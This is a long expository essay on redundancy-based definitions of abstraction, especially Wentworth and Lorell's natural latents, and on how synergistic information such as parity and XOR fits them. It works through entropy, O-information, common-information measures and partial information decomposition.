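# Synergistic Information and Parity: What Redundancy-Based Accounts of Abstraction Leave Out

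## What does it mean to define an abstraction by redundancy?

An abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what matters for prediction. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner give the example of a computer chip in *Natural Abstractions*. We can ignore nearly everything about the electrons and track only the voltages at certain points, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logic circuit, and most predictions stay almost as good. Discarding detail at random would give a useless summary, so something must distinguish useful summaries from useless ones.

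John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has spent several years developing a theory of what abstraction is, much of it with his colleague David Lorell. Their theory is based on redundant information, which one can recover from each of several parts of a system separately. The opposite kind is synergistic information, which a set of parts carries jointly but no proper subset carries. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even (for two bits, their XOR). Synergy poses an obvious difficulty for an account based on redundancy, and the dispute is over whether that counts against the account.

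### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns Y. When it is zero, Y determines X.

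Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). A fair coin flip and an accurate written record of it share 1 bit. If the record is wrong one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits.

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z), so someone who already knows Z learns nothing about Y from X. For example, two flips of a bent coin are conditionally independent given the coin's bias. Seeing heads on the first flip makes heads on the second more likely for someone who doesn't know the bias, but doesn't change the probability for someone who does.

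For larger sets, the total correlation measures every kind of dependence in a single number. It is the sum of the parts' entropies minus their joint entropy, H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ). Three accurate records of one fair coin flip have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits, while three separate flips have a total correlation of zero.

### The spinning gear

Wentworth's usual illustration is a gear turning in a gearbox. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he imagines measuring the atoms in a few tiny patches of its surface, each containing a hundred or so atoms. The atoms jitter, but averaging their velocities around the gear's centre in any patch gives a fair estimate of the rotation speed. Conversely, someone who knows the speed can predict the average motion of a patch that nobody has measured. The exact velocity of one atom is useless for both purposes, because no distant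 patch helps to reconstruct it.

One reason to expect concepts to be like the rotation speed is physical. Interactions are local, and noise and chaos destroy most information as it travels, so whatever reaches a distant observer must have survived in many places along the way. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* also gives an argument from language. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways of sorting one-megabyte images into those that fit a word and those that do not, yet people usually grasp a new word from one to five examples, so they must have noticed the pattern before they heard the word. Since no two people see the same samples of the world, the pattern also needs to be one that any typical sample reveals.

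Both arguments seem sound for things people encounter in scattered instances or from far away. But neither obviously rules out a concept that observers can read only from a whole object, provided they get to see all of it.

### Convergence is a separate claim

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate two claims that were conflated in this work. The first, which they call the Universality Hypothesis, is that many cognitive systems, human and artificial, learn similar abstractions. The second, the Redundant Information Hypothesis, is that these abstractions are well described mathematically as functions of redundant or conserved information.

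The words "functions of" make the redundancy claim one-directional. Every natural concept must be a function of redundant information, but such a function need not be a natural concept. For example, a gear's rotation speed and temperature are both redundant, and so is any weighted sum of the two, though nobody has a use for that sum. The sum doesn't count against the hypothesis, but a natural concept that was not a function of redundant information would.

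Most of the experimental evidence concerns universality, and it is still unsettled. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks converge toward a common representation as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth whether or not the representations agree. After they corrected for this, the apparent global convergence largely disappeared, though networks still agreed about which items are near neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) later traced the disappearance to a possible artefact of the correction, which had calibrated a maximum taken over the networks' layers. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

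Whether networks converge on the same features will settle little about redundancy, because two networks could agree perfectly on a feature that no single part of their input carries. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares learners to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because similar pressures shaped them. Learners may likewise converge because they share training pressures, in which case their concepts would reflect the learners more than the world. The paper's example is an image classifier that labels apples as people do until someone alters a few pixels by barely noticeable amounts, after which it confidently labels the image a toaster. Such fragile convergence is compatible with universality in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't particularly support a mathematical account of what the shared concepts are.

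### The conditions in symbols

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the parts, that is, the variables into which someone has divided the system. A latent, written Λ, is a variable, possibly unobserved, that a model uses to summarise or explain the parts. The theory puts these conditions on it:

- Mediation: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ). The parts are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything they have to do with one another.
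- Strong redundancy: H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. Every single part determines the latent.
- Weak redundancy: H(Λ | X₋ᵢ) = 0 for every i, where X₋ᵢ stands for all the parts except Xᵢ. One can remove any one part and still determine the latent.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use the strong form of redundancy and prove that such a latent translates between agents who make the same predictions. Because real systems meet the conditions only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error ε in each. For redundancy, this means H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε. For mediation, the error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it equals the average total correlation that remains among the parts once Λ is known.

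With two parts, strong and weak redundancy coincide, since removing one part leaves exactly one. With more parts, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy, but not the reverse. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives the example of a thousand rolls of a biased die. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all thousand, so the bias is weakly redundant, but one roll reveals hardly anything about it. The temperature of a bucket of water, by contrast, is strongly redundant, because a thermometer gives the same reading wherever it is placed. (The post's redundancy conditions are slightly looser than the ones above, because they require only that the smaller set of parts be as informative about Λ as the whole set, which may itself leave some doubt.) The usual remedy for the die is to change the parts. If the first 500 rolls are one part and the last 500 another, each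 part gives a decent estimate of the bias, and strong redundancy holds approximately.

Some systems have no natural latent. One example is three flips of a coin of unknown bias, with each flip as a part. Under strong redundancy the first flip has to determine Λ, and a flip has only two outcomes, so Λ is either a constant or equivalent to that flip. A constant fails mediation because the flips are correlated. Λ would then have to be equivalent to the first flip, but this fails redundancy because the second flip does not determine the first. There is still no natural latent if small errors are allowed.

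If two parts have an exact natural latent Λ, each part determines it, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The parts therefore obey a deterministic constraint, in that a quantity computed from the first always equals a quantity computed from the second. Mediation also requires the parts to be independent apart from this constraint. Wentworth and Lorell show that the converse holds too, so looking for exact natural latents amounts to looking for such constraints.

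### Temperature as a natural latent

The standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, with its temperature as the latent variable. The parts are chunks of gas, each large enough to hold a great many atoms and far enough from the others that they do not interact directly.

Redundancy holds because the temperature can be estimated very precisely from any one chunk. In a simple ideal gas, the motions of N atoms determine the temperature to within a relative error of about √(2/(3N)). For a chunk of 10¹⁸ atoms, which fills about a twenty-fifth of a cubic centimetre under ordinary conditions, the error is less than one part in a billion. If Λ is the temperature rounded to a thousandth of a degree, any two such chunks will almost always give the same Λ, and H(Λ | Xᵢ) is close to zero.

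Mediation holds because the atoms' motion is chaotic. Each collision amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so the detailed state of one chunk soon gives no usable information about the detailed state of a distant one. The chunks still have the energy in common, because collisions conserve it, and in a sealed container of known size and contents the temperature can be used in place of the energy. Given the temperature, the chunks are very nearly independent. For a gas in a piston, where volume and contents can also vary, mediation requires the pressure as well as the temperature.

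The result depends on how the gas is divided into parts. If the parts are single atoms, strong redundancy fails badly because one atom's speed barely constrains the temperature. Weak redundancy still holds because the temperature can be estimated from the other atoms when one is left out. Chan and colleagues make the same point with a simpler system, two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. The particles' positions share information, but a physicist might just as well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the redundancy disappears in those variables. Both descriptions are in common use, and the theory does not yet have a rule for choosing between them.

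### The older definition: redrawing the parts

Before natural latents, Wentworth defined redundant information by a resampling procedure in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. The procedure starts with actual values for all the parts. It discards the value of one part and draws a new one from that part's probability distribution given the current values of all the others. It then does the same with another part, and continues for a very long time. The redundant information is whatever we can still learn about the original values from the final ones, written I(X⁰; X^∞). Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it hoping that the final values won't depend on the starting ones, whereas Wentworth is interested in the dependence that remains.

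Over many redraws, only information that each redraw preserves perfectly will last. For example, if a written record of a coin flip is always accurate, redrawing either the flip or the record from the other restores its original value, and the one bit they share survives indefinitely. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a one-in-ten chance of introducing an error, and the errors accumulate. After twenty redraws, the latest value matches the original record only about 50.6% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

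That standard is hard for a finite system to meet, and it gets harder with more time. Suppose n people measure a stick, each with a typical error of σ, and someone alternately redraws the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. The length drifts by about σ/√n in each round, and by about σ√(T/n) over T rounds. It stays close to its starting value if the measurements far outnumber the rounds, but ends up far from it if the rounds far outnumber the measurements. Wentworth deals with this by considering infinitely large systems, though he acknowledges that he mostly ignores the question of which limit to take first. The same post also offers a theorem that interactions between parts stay local after one fixes the conserved information, but Chan and colleagues report that Wentworth now considers its proof incorrect.

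The procedure is closer to weak redundancy than to strong. Information survives a redraw whenever the other n − 1 parts together determine it, even if none of them does so alone. Chan and colleagues remark that one would probably want to redraw several parts at a time, to keep only information present in many places. Wentworth and Lorell later used redrawing to calculate latents. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, they redraw every part once, simultaneously, each from the original values of the others. If a strongly redundant natural latent exists over three or more parts, the redrawn set is itself an approximate natural latent, with errors at most a fixed multiple of the best available. Large errors therefore rule out any much better latent for those parts.

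In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) describes natural latents as a foothold on the problem, arguably the only rigorous one so far. He lists several things the theory still lacks, including an account of how high-level variables obey laws and of which ways of representing them are natural. He does not list synergy, though a reader had already raised it in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, asking how a theory centred on redundancy would handle synergistic information. The reply was that this was an active topic of work. Rotation speed and temperature are easy cases, since the speed can be determined from any patch of the gear and the temperature from any chunk of the gas. The open question is how the theory handles information that is in the whole but not in any part.

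## How does joint information differ from copying and from correlation?

Information that is in a whole but in none of its parts requires at least three variables, because any dependence between two variables is already visible in the pair. Three small systems show how it differs from more familiar kinds of dependence. In each system, every bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The tables leave out combinations that never occur.

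Suppose three people record the same fair coin flip without error.

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose instead that there is a single record, Y, of the flip X, and that it is wrong one time in ten.

| X | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

Now flip two fair coins and let X₃ be their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each of the four possible outcomes has a probability of 1/4.

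| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair of copies shares 1 bit of information, and the flip and its unreliable record share 0.53 bits. In the XOR system, no pair shares any information. Any two of its three columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each, matching the four equally likely outcomes of two separate coin flips. Yet any two of the bits determine the third. A review, *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), uses this example to show that variables can depend on one another even when every pair is independent. Most analysts start by computing the correlation between every pair, which here would give the same zeros as for three separate flips.

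The construction works for any number of bits. If all n-bit strings with an even number of 1s are equally likely, then any n − 1 of the bits are independent fair coin flips, and together they determine the remaining bit. With n = 3, this is the XOR system.

### Total correlation and O-information

The total correlation is 2 bits for the three copies and 3 − 2 = 1 bit for the XOR system, but it doesn't show the kind of dependence. Two exact copies of one flip plus a separate flip also have a total correlation of 1 bit, but no synergy.

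To tell such cases apart, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed the O-information, written Ω:

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)]

For the three copies, every entropy in the formula is 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1. For the XOR system, the joint entropy is 2 bits, the entropy of each single bit is 1, and the entropy of each pair is 2, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. Ω is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when synergy outweighs redundancy.

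| System | Shared by each pair | Total correlation | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 1 bit | 2 bits | +1 bit |
| Two copies and a separate flip | 1 bit for the copies, otherwise 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two flips and their XOR | 0 | 1 bit | −1 bit |

The formula is easier to understand as the total correlation minus the amount of randomness that an observer could recover from more than one part of the system. Rosas and colleagues interpret the total correlation as the strength of the constraints that tie the variables together. Three copies obey two constraints (X₂ = X₁ and X₃ = X₁) and share one random bit, so Ω = 2 − 1 = 1. The XOR system obeys one constraint and has two random bits, so Ω = 1 − 2 = −1.

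The contrast grows with the size of the system. With n copies, the total correlation is n − 1 and Ω is n − 2. With n bits of even parity, the total correlation is still 1 and Ω is −(n − 2). At n = 1,000, the copies have 999 bits of total correlation and the parity system has one, so a ranking by total correlation would put parity near the bottom.

The O-information, Ω, is easy to misread for two reasons. It measures the balance between redundancy and synergy, so a system with plenty of both can score zero. It also depends on which variables one includes. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, prove that Ω is never negative for a "naive Bayes" model, in which one variable is a common cause and all the others are independent once it is known. In such a model, Ω equals the total correlation among the others. Mediation requires this same structure of a latent and its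 parts. If we add a fourth variable Λ = (X₁, X₂) to the XOR system, the three bits are independent given Λ, because Λ determines all of them, and Ω goes from −1 to +1. Adding a latent that mediates can therefore hide synergy among the parts from this measure. Liardi and colleagues also point out that analysts often choose tree-shaped models, in which each variable has at most one direct cause, because they are easy to fit. These models can't be synergy-dominated either, so analysts who use them will tend to underestimate synergy in their data.

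### What two variables have exactly in common

The unreliable record differs from a copy in a way that mutual information doesn't measure. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of X and Y as the largest entropy of any variable Q that one can compute from X alone and also from Y alone. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (Banerjee, 2015) describes a way to find it. One draws a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, then joins two dots if their values can occur together. If the dots form separate clusters, the cluster label is the Q with the largest entropy.

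With an exact copy, there are two clusters, one for 0 and one for 1, so the common information is 1 bit. If the record is sometimes wrong, even one time in a billion, all four combinations are possible, the dots form a single cluster, and the common information is 0. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) describes the measure as the rate at which people could extract the same random bits from X and from Y. If one person had an endless series of flips and another had the unreliable records of them, they could not extract matching bits at any positive rate without communicating.

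Under exact strong redundancy, a latent can't contain more than the Gács–Körner common information of the parts, which is 1 bit for three copies and 0 for the XOR system. The exact condition would also exclude nearly everything in a noisy world, so the tolerance ε is very important. If Λ is the flip X and the record Y is wrong one time in ten, then H(Λ | Y) is 0.47 bits, which is a large error for a one-bit latent. If the record is wrong one time in a thousand, the error is 0.011 bits, and Λ is redundant for most practical purposes even though the exact common information is still zero.

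Aaron Wyner defined a different common information, which corresponds to mediation. It is the least information a variable can carry about X and Y if knowing that variable makes them independent. Copying a hidden fair bit twice, each time with an error rate of about 5.3%, is one way to produce the flip and its unreliable record. The two copies are independent given the hidden bit, which carries about 0.87 bits of information about the pair, the minimum for such a variable. The pair's Wyner common information is therefore about 0.87 bits, while its mutual information is 0.53 bits and the two copies have nothing exactly in common.

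Banerjee notes that the Gács–Körner common information of X and Y is never greater than their mutual information, which is never greater than their Wyner common information. The three are equal when some Q can be computed from X alone and from Y alone, and X and Y are independent given Q. These are the conditions for an exact natural latent over two parts, though Banerjee was studying something else. The gap between the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures therefore gives some idea of how far two variables are from having a natural latent.

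### Synergy about a target and synergy among the parts

Discussions of XOR often confuse synergy among the parts of a system with synergistic information about something outside it. Suppose a system consists of two independent fair coin flips, X₁ and X₂. Their total correlation is 0, so there is no synergy between them. If T is a quantity outside the system equal to their XOR, neither flip alone reveals anything about T, but together they determine it. The pair therefore has 1 bit of synergistic information about T.

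The theory of natural latents concerns dependence among parts. Two separate coin flips have no dependence for a latent to explain, and their XOR is just one of many functions that someone might compute from them, so it would be strange to fault a theory of abstraction for leaving it out. The case is harder for the theory if the system has a third part that equals the XOR, because the three parts then constrain one another and someone who has seen two of them can predict the third.

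The O-information, Ω, of any two variables is zero, so it can't register their synergy about a target unless the target is included as another variable. Liardi and colleagues show that if the inputs are independent and the target is any function of them, Ω is never positive, and its size is the dependence that appears among the inputs once one learns the output. Learning the XOR of two coin flips makes them perfectly dependent, since one flip then determines the other, and Ω = −1. Learning their AND, which is 1 only when both flips are 1, makes them only weakly dependent, and Ω is about −0.19. Mild synergy like this arises whenever independent causes have a joint effect.

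### Two distributions with the same entropies

Joint information cannot always be detected by computing entropies, no matter how many are computed. James and Crutchfield (2016) show this in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* with a pair of distributions. Each distribution has three variables, X, Y and Z, and each variable consists of two binary digits. Both distributions have eight possible outcomes, each with probability 1/8.

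| Dyadic: X | Y | Z | Triadic: X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 00 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 00 | 10 | 00 | 10 | 10 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 00 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 | 11 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 01 |

In the "dyadic" distribution, each pair of variables shares one of three separate coin flips. The first digit of X equals the second digit of Y, the first digit of Y equals the second digit of Z, and the first digit of Z equals the second digit of X. The "triadic" distribution combines two of the earlier systems. The first digits of X, Y and Z form an XOR system, and the second digits are three copies of a separate flip.

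In both distributions, each variable has an entropy of 2 bits, each pair has 3 bits, and all three together have 3 bits. Any quantity computed by adding and subtracting these entropies is therefore the same for both. The mutual information of each pair is 1 bit, the total correlation is 3 bits, and the O-information is 0. In the triadic distribution, the O-information is 0 because the +1 from the copies cancels the −1 from the XOR, while the dyadic distribution has no such terms to cancel.

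The Gács–Körner common information of all three variables does distinguish the two distributions. It is 1 bit in the triadic distribution, where X, Y and Z all carry the same digit, and 0 in the dyadic one. In the dyadic distribution, anything that can be computed from X alone and also from Y alone depends only on the flip they share, and Z is independent of that flip. Strong redundancy therefore detects the copied digit in the triadic distribution but no copying in the dyadic one, even though every pair of dyadic variables shares an exact copy of a flip.

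James and Crutchfield tried more than two dozen measures, and only five could tell the dyadic distribution from the triadic one. One of the five measures how much of the dependence the pairs alone account for. It takes the highest-entropy distribution with the same pairwise distributions as the original and calculates how far its entropy falls below the 6 bits that three independent two-bit variables would have. The pairs account for all 3 bits of dependence in the dyadic distribution but only 2 in the triadic one, where the remaining bit is the XOR. *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) reports a three-way interaction term that is zero for the dyadic distribution and strongly negative for the triadic one.

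James and Crutchfield describe an experimenter who puts three probes into a cluster of neurons. Each probe touches two cells and records which of them are active. From entropies alone, the experimenter could not tell whether the cluster contains three synchronised pairs, or a synchronised trio next to a trio that computes an XOR. Knowing which digit belongs to which cell helps here, but one can hide an XOR more thoroughly by replacing each of its three bits with two random bits whose XOR equals the original. The original relation then appears only after someone has grouped the six new variables into the right three pairs. In general, the number of groupings to search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

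### The sample-size curve

We can also compare these structures by how much of a system an observer needs to see. For a chosen quantity T, the sample-size curve shows how much information m randomly drawn parts, out of n, give about T on average as m varies.

Consider four ways a system of 1,000 parts could carry a fair bit T. First, every part could be a copy of T. Second, each part could be a weak clue that is 1 with probability 0.55 if T is 1 and 0.45 if T is 0, independently of the other parts given T. Third, the parts could form a threshold code, in which any 500 parts determine T and any 499 reveal nothing about it. Fourth, the parts could be random except that their parity is T.

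| Parts seen | Copies | Weak clues | Threshold code | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 499 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.997 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.997 | 1 | 1 |

A single weak clue is nearly as uninformative as a single bit of a parity system, but an observer who counts the 1s in a few hundred weak clues can be fairly sure of T. As with the biased die, treating each half of the clues as a part comes close to satisfying strong redundancy, since each half gives about 0.95 bits. No half of a parity system gives any information.

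So "no single part reveals much" covers two different cases, which should be kept separate in an argument about what observers can learn from samples. Most everyday averages, such as a population's mean height or a coin's bias, behave like the weak clues.

Blume-Kohout and Zurek (2004) use the same kind of curve in *A simple example of "Quantum Darwinism"*. They consider a quantum system whose surroundings consist of many small pieces, and plot how much m randomly chosen pieces reveal about the system. If each piece gives independent information, the curve is a straight line. If the pieces store the information redundantly, it rises steeply and levels off. If the pieces encode the information jointly, it stays near zero until an observer has about half of them, then climbs abruptly. This last curve resembles the threshold code's more than parity's, and its halfway point comes from a symmetry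 of the quantum states they study. Ordinary bits have no such symmetry, and a parity can remain unknown until the observer has the last part.

### Dividing information into redundant, unique and synergistic amounts

The O-information gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy, and one might want to know the amount of each. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced the best-known scheme for this, partial information decomposition. It concerns what some sources reveal about a chosen target. With two sources, S₁ and S₂, and a target T, it divides the information into four amounts:

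- I(S₁, S₂; T) = redundant + unique to S₁ + unique to S₂ + synergistic
- I(S₁; T) = redundant + unique to S₁
- I(S₂; T) = redundant + unique to S₂

If T is the XOR of two fair flips, each flip alone provides 0 bits of information about T. Provided that no amount is negative, the redundant and unique amounts are then all 0, and the synergistic amount is 1 bit. In most other cases, the three equations don't determine the four amounts, so one of them needs a separate definition.

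Williams and Beer define redundancy by calculating how much each source reveals about each possible value of the target, taking the smaller figure for each value, and averaging these minimums over the target's values. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, object that this compares how much the sources reveal without checking whether they reveal the same thing. Suppose the target is a two-digit binary code and each source is one of its digits, chosen by a separate coin flip. Each source gives 1 bit about every possible code, so the definition yields 1 bit of redundant information, and the equations then give 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. But the digits are independent, so the obvious description is that each source contributes 1 unique bit.

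The same flaw prevents the measure from distinguishing the dyadic and triadic distributions. James and Crutchfield report that, with Z as the target, the original measure gives 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit for both. Later measures give the dyadic distribution 2 unique bits, one from X and one from Y, but still give the triadic distribution 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit.

Harder and colleagues proposed a further axiom, the identity property, to exclude the unwanted result. It requires that when the target is a copy of the two sources, their redundancy about it equals their mutual information. Several definitions meet this requirement with two sources, including the formula in Lyu, Clark and Raviv's *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025). This formula replaces S₁ with a stand-in that has the same relation to the target but is independent of S₂ once the target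 is known. The redundancy is the mutual information between the stand-in and S₂. The choice of definition considerably changes the values for the AND of two fair coin flips. Williams and Beer's measure gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy, while this formula gives 0.08 and 0.27.

### Why the desired properties conflict

Three sources require more amounts than two. For instance, some information might be available both from S₁ alone and from S₂ and S₃ together, and this needs its own amount. There are 18 amounts for three sources and 166 for four. More seriously, the properties people want from these amounts start to contradict one another. Rauh and colleagues proved this in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), and the contradiction comes from XOR.

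Let the sources be two fair coin flips and their XOR, and let the target be all three bits together. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target has an entropy of only 2 bits. Each source reveals 1 bit about it. If no amount of information is negative, the three sources can't each provide a separate bit when the total is 2 bits, so at least one pair must have some redundancy. But the target is effectively a copy of any two sources, and those two are independent of each other. By the identity property, every pair therefore has a redundancy of 0, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

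Lyu and colleagues show that no rule for adding up the amounts can solve the problem while the other axioms stand. They compare the system just described with one built from three separate XOR systems. Each source gets one bit from each XOR system, and the target consists of one bit from S₁, one from S₂ and one from S₃, each taken from a different XOR system. In both cases the decomposition has three amounts of 1 bit, each available from one source alone or from the other two jointly. But the total information is 2 bits in the original system and 3 bits in the new one, so no formula could recover the total from the amounts. In the original system, the three amounts are aspects of a single XOR relation, which the decomposition cannot record.

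In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that a conflict arises even without the controversial identity property, and with only two sources. They use three properties that ordinary mutual information has: no amount is negative, relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing, and one can work out the redundancy about a two-part target in steps, first for one component and then for the other, given the first.

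In their example, the sources are two fair coin flips, and the target consists of the first flip and the XOR of the two. If we start with the first flip, the second source reveals nothing about it, so there is no redundancy. Once we know the first flip, the first source adds nothing, so the total redundancy is 0. If we start with the XOR instead, neither source alone reveals anything about it. But once we know the XOR, each flip determines the other, so both sources fully reveal the remaining component, and the total redundancy is 1 bit. The total therefore depends on the order in which we consider the target's components. Any two of the three properties are compatible, but every decomposition must give up at least one.

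Despite these results, the defining equations still make XOR synergistic as long as no amount is negative, but the amount of synergy in a mixed system depends on the chosen definition. James and Crutchfield reject the scheme for a separate reason: it requires one variable to be the target, and often nothing in the system determines which one. If Z is the target in the triadic distribution, the decomposition accounts for 2 of the distribution's 3 bits and leaves the third unclassified. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) proposes counting 1 bit as shared by all three variables and 2 as synergistic bits that come from the XOR.

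Some work also avoids a full decomposition. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, give a consistent scheme for three variables that serve as their own target. They use the Gács–Körner common information as the three-way redundancy, and they leave one of the three equal amounts that an XOR produces out of the final sum, so the total is the correct 2 bits. They argue that no similar correction is available in general. *Shannon observables* (2025) computes only summary figures for redundancy and synergy that are the same under every definition, rather than the individual amounts. This seems more practical for large systems.

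Wentworth has been interested in redundancy about a target, but Chan and colleagues report that he doesn't find partial information decomposition useful for his purposes. It deals with small systems, whereas he works in the limit of very many parts, and he doesn't expect any definition of redundancy for small systems to have the properties he wants. The impossibility results support his view of small systems but are less encouraging about large ones. Matthias and colleagues show that the conflicts persist for any fixed number of sources, because one can always add more sources to the two or three that cause the problem. A theory of the limit might reasonably ignore relations among a handful of parts out of billions, but this wouldn't deal with parity in general, because a parity can involve every part of a system. Adding parts then only increases the number that an observer has to see to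 determine it.

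## What do the redundancy tests say about a parity system?

The results depend on whether the parity can vary. If someone flips n fair coins, the flips are independent and their parity is equally likely to be odd or even. Parity fails every test in this case, and it's hard to see why it should pass. If a source produces only strings with an even number of 1s, the parity never varies and the bits constrain one another. Strong redundancy then allows only an empty latent, while weak redundancy allows the whole string as a latent.

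### Independent bits, with their parity as the latent

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent fair bits, with n at least 2, and let the proposed latent T be their parity. T has an entropy of 1 bit.

- Strong redundancy: H(T | Xᵢ) = 1, because the bits that remain unknown still make T equally likely to be odd or even.
- Weak redundancy: H(T | X₋ᵢ) = 1, because the one missing bit decides the parity.
- Mediation: given T, each bit still has an entropy of 1, but the joint entropy falls from n to n − 1. The total correlation given T is therefore n − (n − 1) = 1 bit.

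Both redundancy errors are as large as they can be for a one-bit latent. The mediation result is odder, because the bits start with a total correlation of 0 and learning the latent makes them dependent, when a latent is supposed to remove dependence.

A commenter on *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* makes the same calculations and contrasts parity with the energy of a gas. Someone who leaves out one atom can still estimate the energy well, because each atom contributes only a little to the total, but someone who leaves out one bit knows nothing about the parity. (The thread began with a parity that a system conserves over time, which is a different case because every complete snapshot reveals it.)

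A constant, by contrast, passes both tests exactly, because every part trivially determines it and the bits are already independent. So these bits do have a natural latent, but it carries no information. In the comments on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, a reader asked whether a blob of random noise would count as an abstraction. The reply was that a mean or spread common to several blobs would count, but that if everything is independent there is nothing to abstract. This seems right for the coin flips, since nothing in their distribution singles out parity from any other function of them. Someone who has bet on the parity will care about it, but because of the bet rather than the distribution.

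### A string with even parity

Now let the source choose uniformly among the n-bit strings with an even number of 1s, where n is at least 3. The string's entropy is n − 1 bits, and its total correlation is 1 bit.

For strong redundancy, it helps to have an inequality that holds for any latent Λ and any two parts:

H(Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

This follows from the identity H(Λ) = I(Λ; X₁) + H(Λ | X₁) and a bound on I(Λ; X₁). Together, Λ and X₂ give at least as much information about X₁ as Λ alone. X₂ gives I(X₁; X₂), and Λ adds at most H(Λ | X₂), so I(Λ; X₁) is at most I(X₁; X₂) + H(Λ | X₂).

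Any two bits of the string share no information, so if each of the two bits determines a variable Λ to within ε, then H(Λ) ≤ 2ε. When ε = 0, Λ must be constant. The Gács–Körner common information of any two bits is also 0. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* uses the clusters that define this measure to find the most informative exactly redundant variable for any two parts, and offers a prize for a proof that something similar always exists when small errors are allowed.

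A constant latent leaves the string's 1 bit of dependence unexplained, so the string has no exact natural latent under strong redundancy. But the shortfall is 1 bit however long the string is, whereas a constant would leave 999 bits unexplained for 1,000 copies of a coin flip. Anyone who accepts a mediation error of 1 bit will therefore treat a 1,000-bit parity string as pure noise. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, since knowing the rule raises the accuracy of predicting the last bit from the other 999 from 50% to 100%.

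Weak redundancy, by contrast, excludes no function of the string, because any n − 1 bits determine the remaining one and so determine the whole string. The whole string also satisfies mediation, because knowing every bit leaves nothing uncertain. It is therefore an exact natural latent in the weak sense, even though it leaves out no detail.

This table gives the errors for several candidate latents, in bits. The strong redundancy error is for whichever part does worst.

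| Latent | Information carried | Mediation error | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first n − 2 bits | n − 2 | 1 | n − 2 | 0 |
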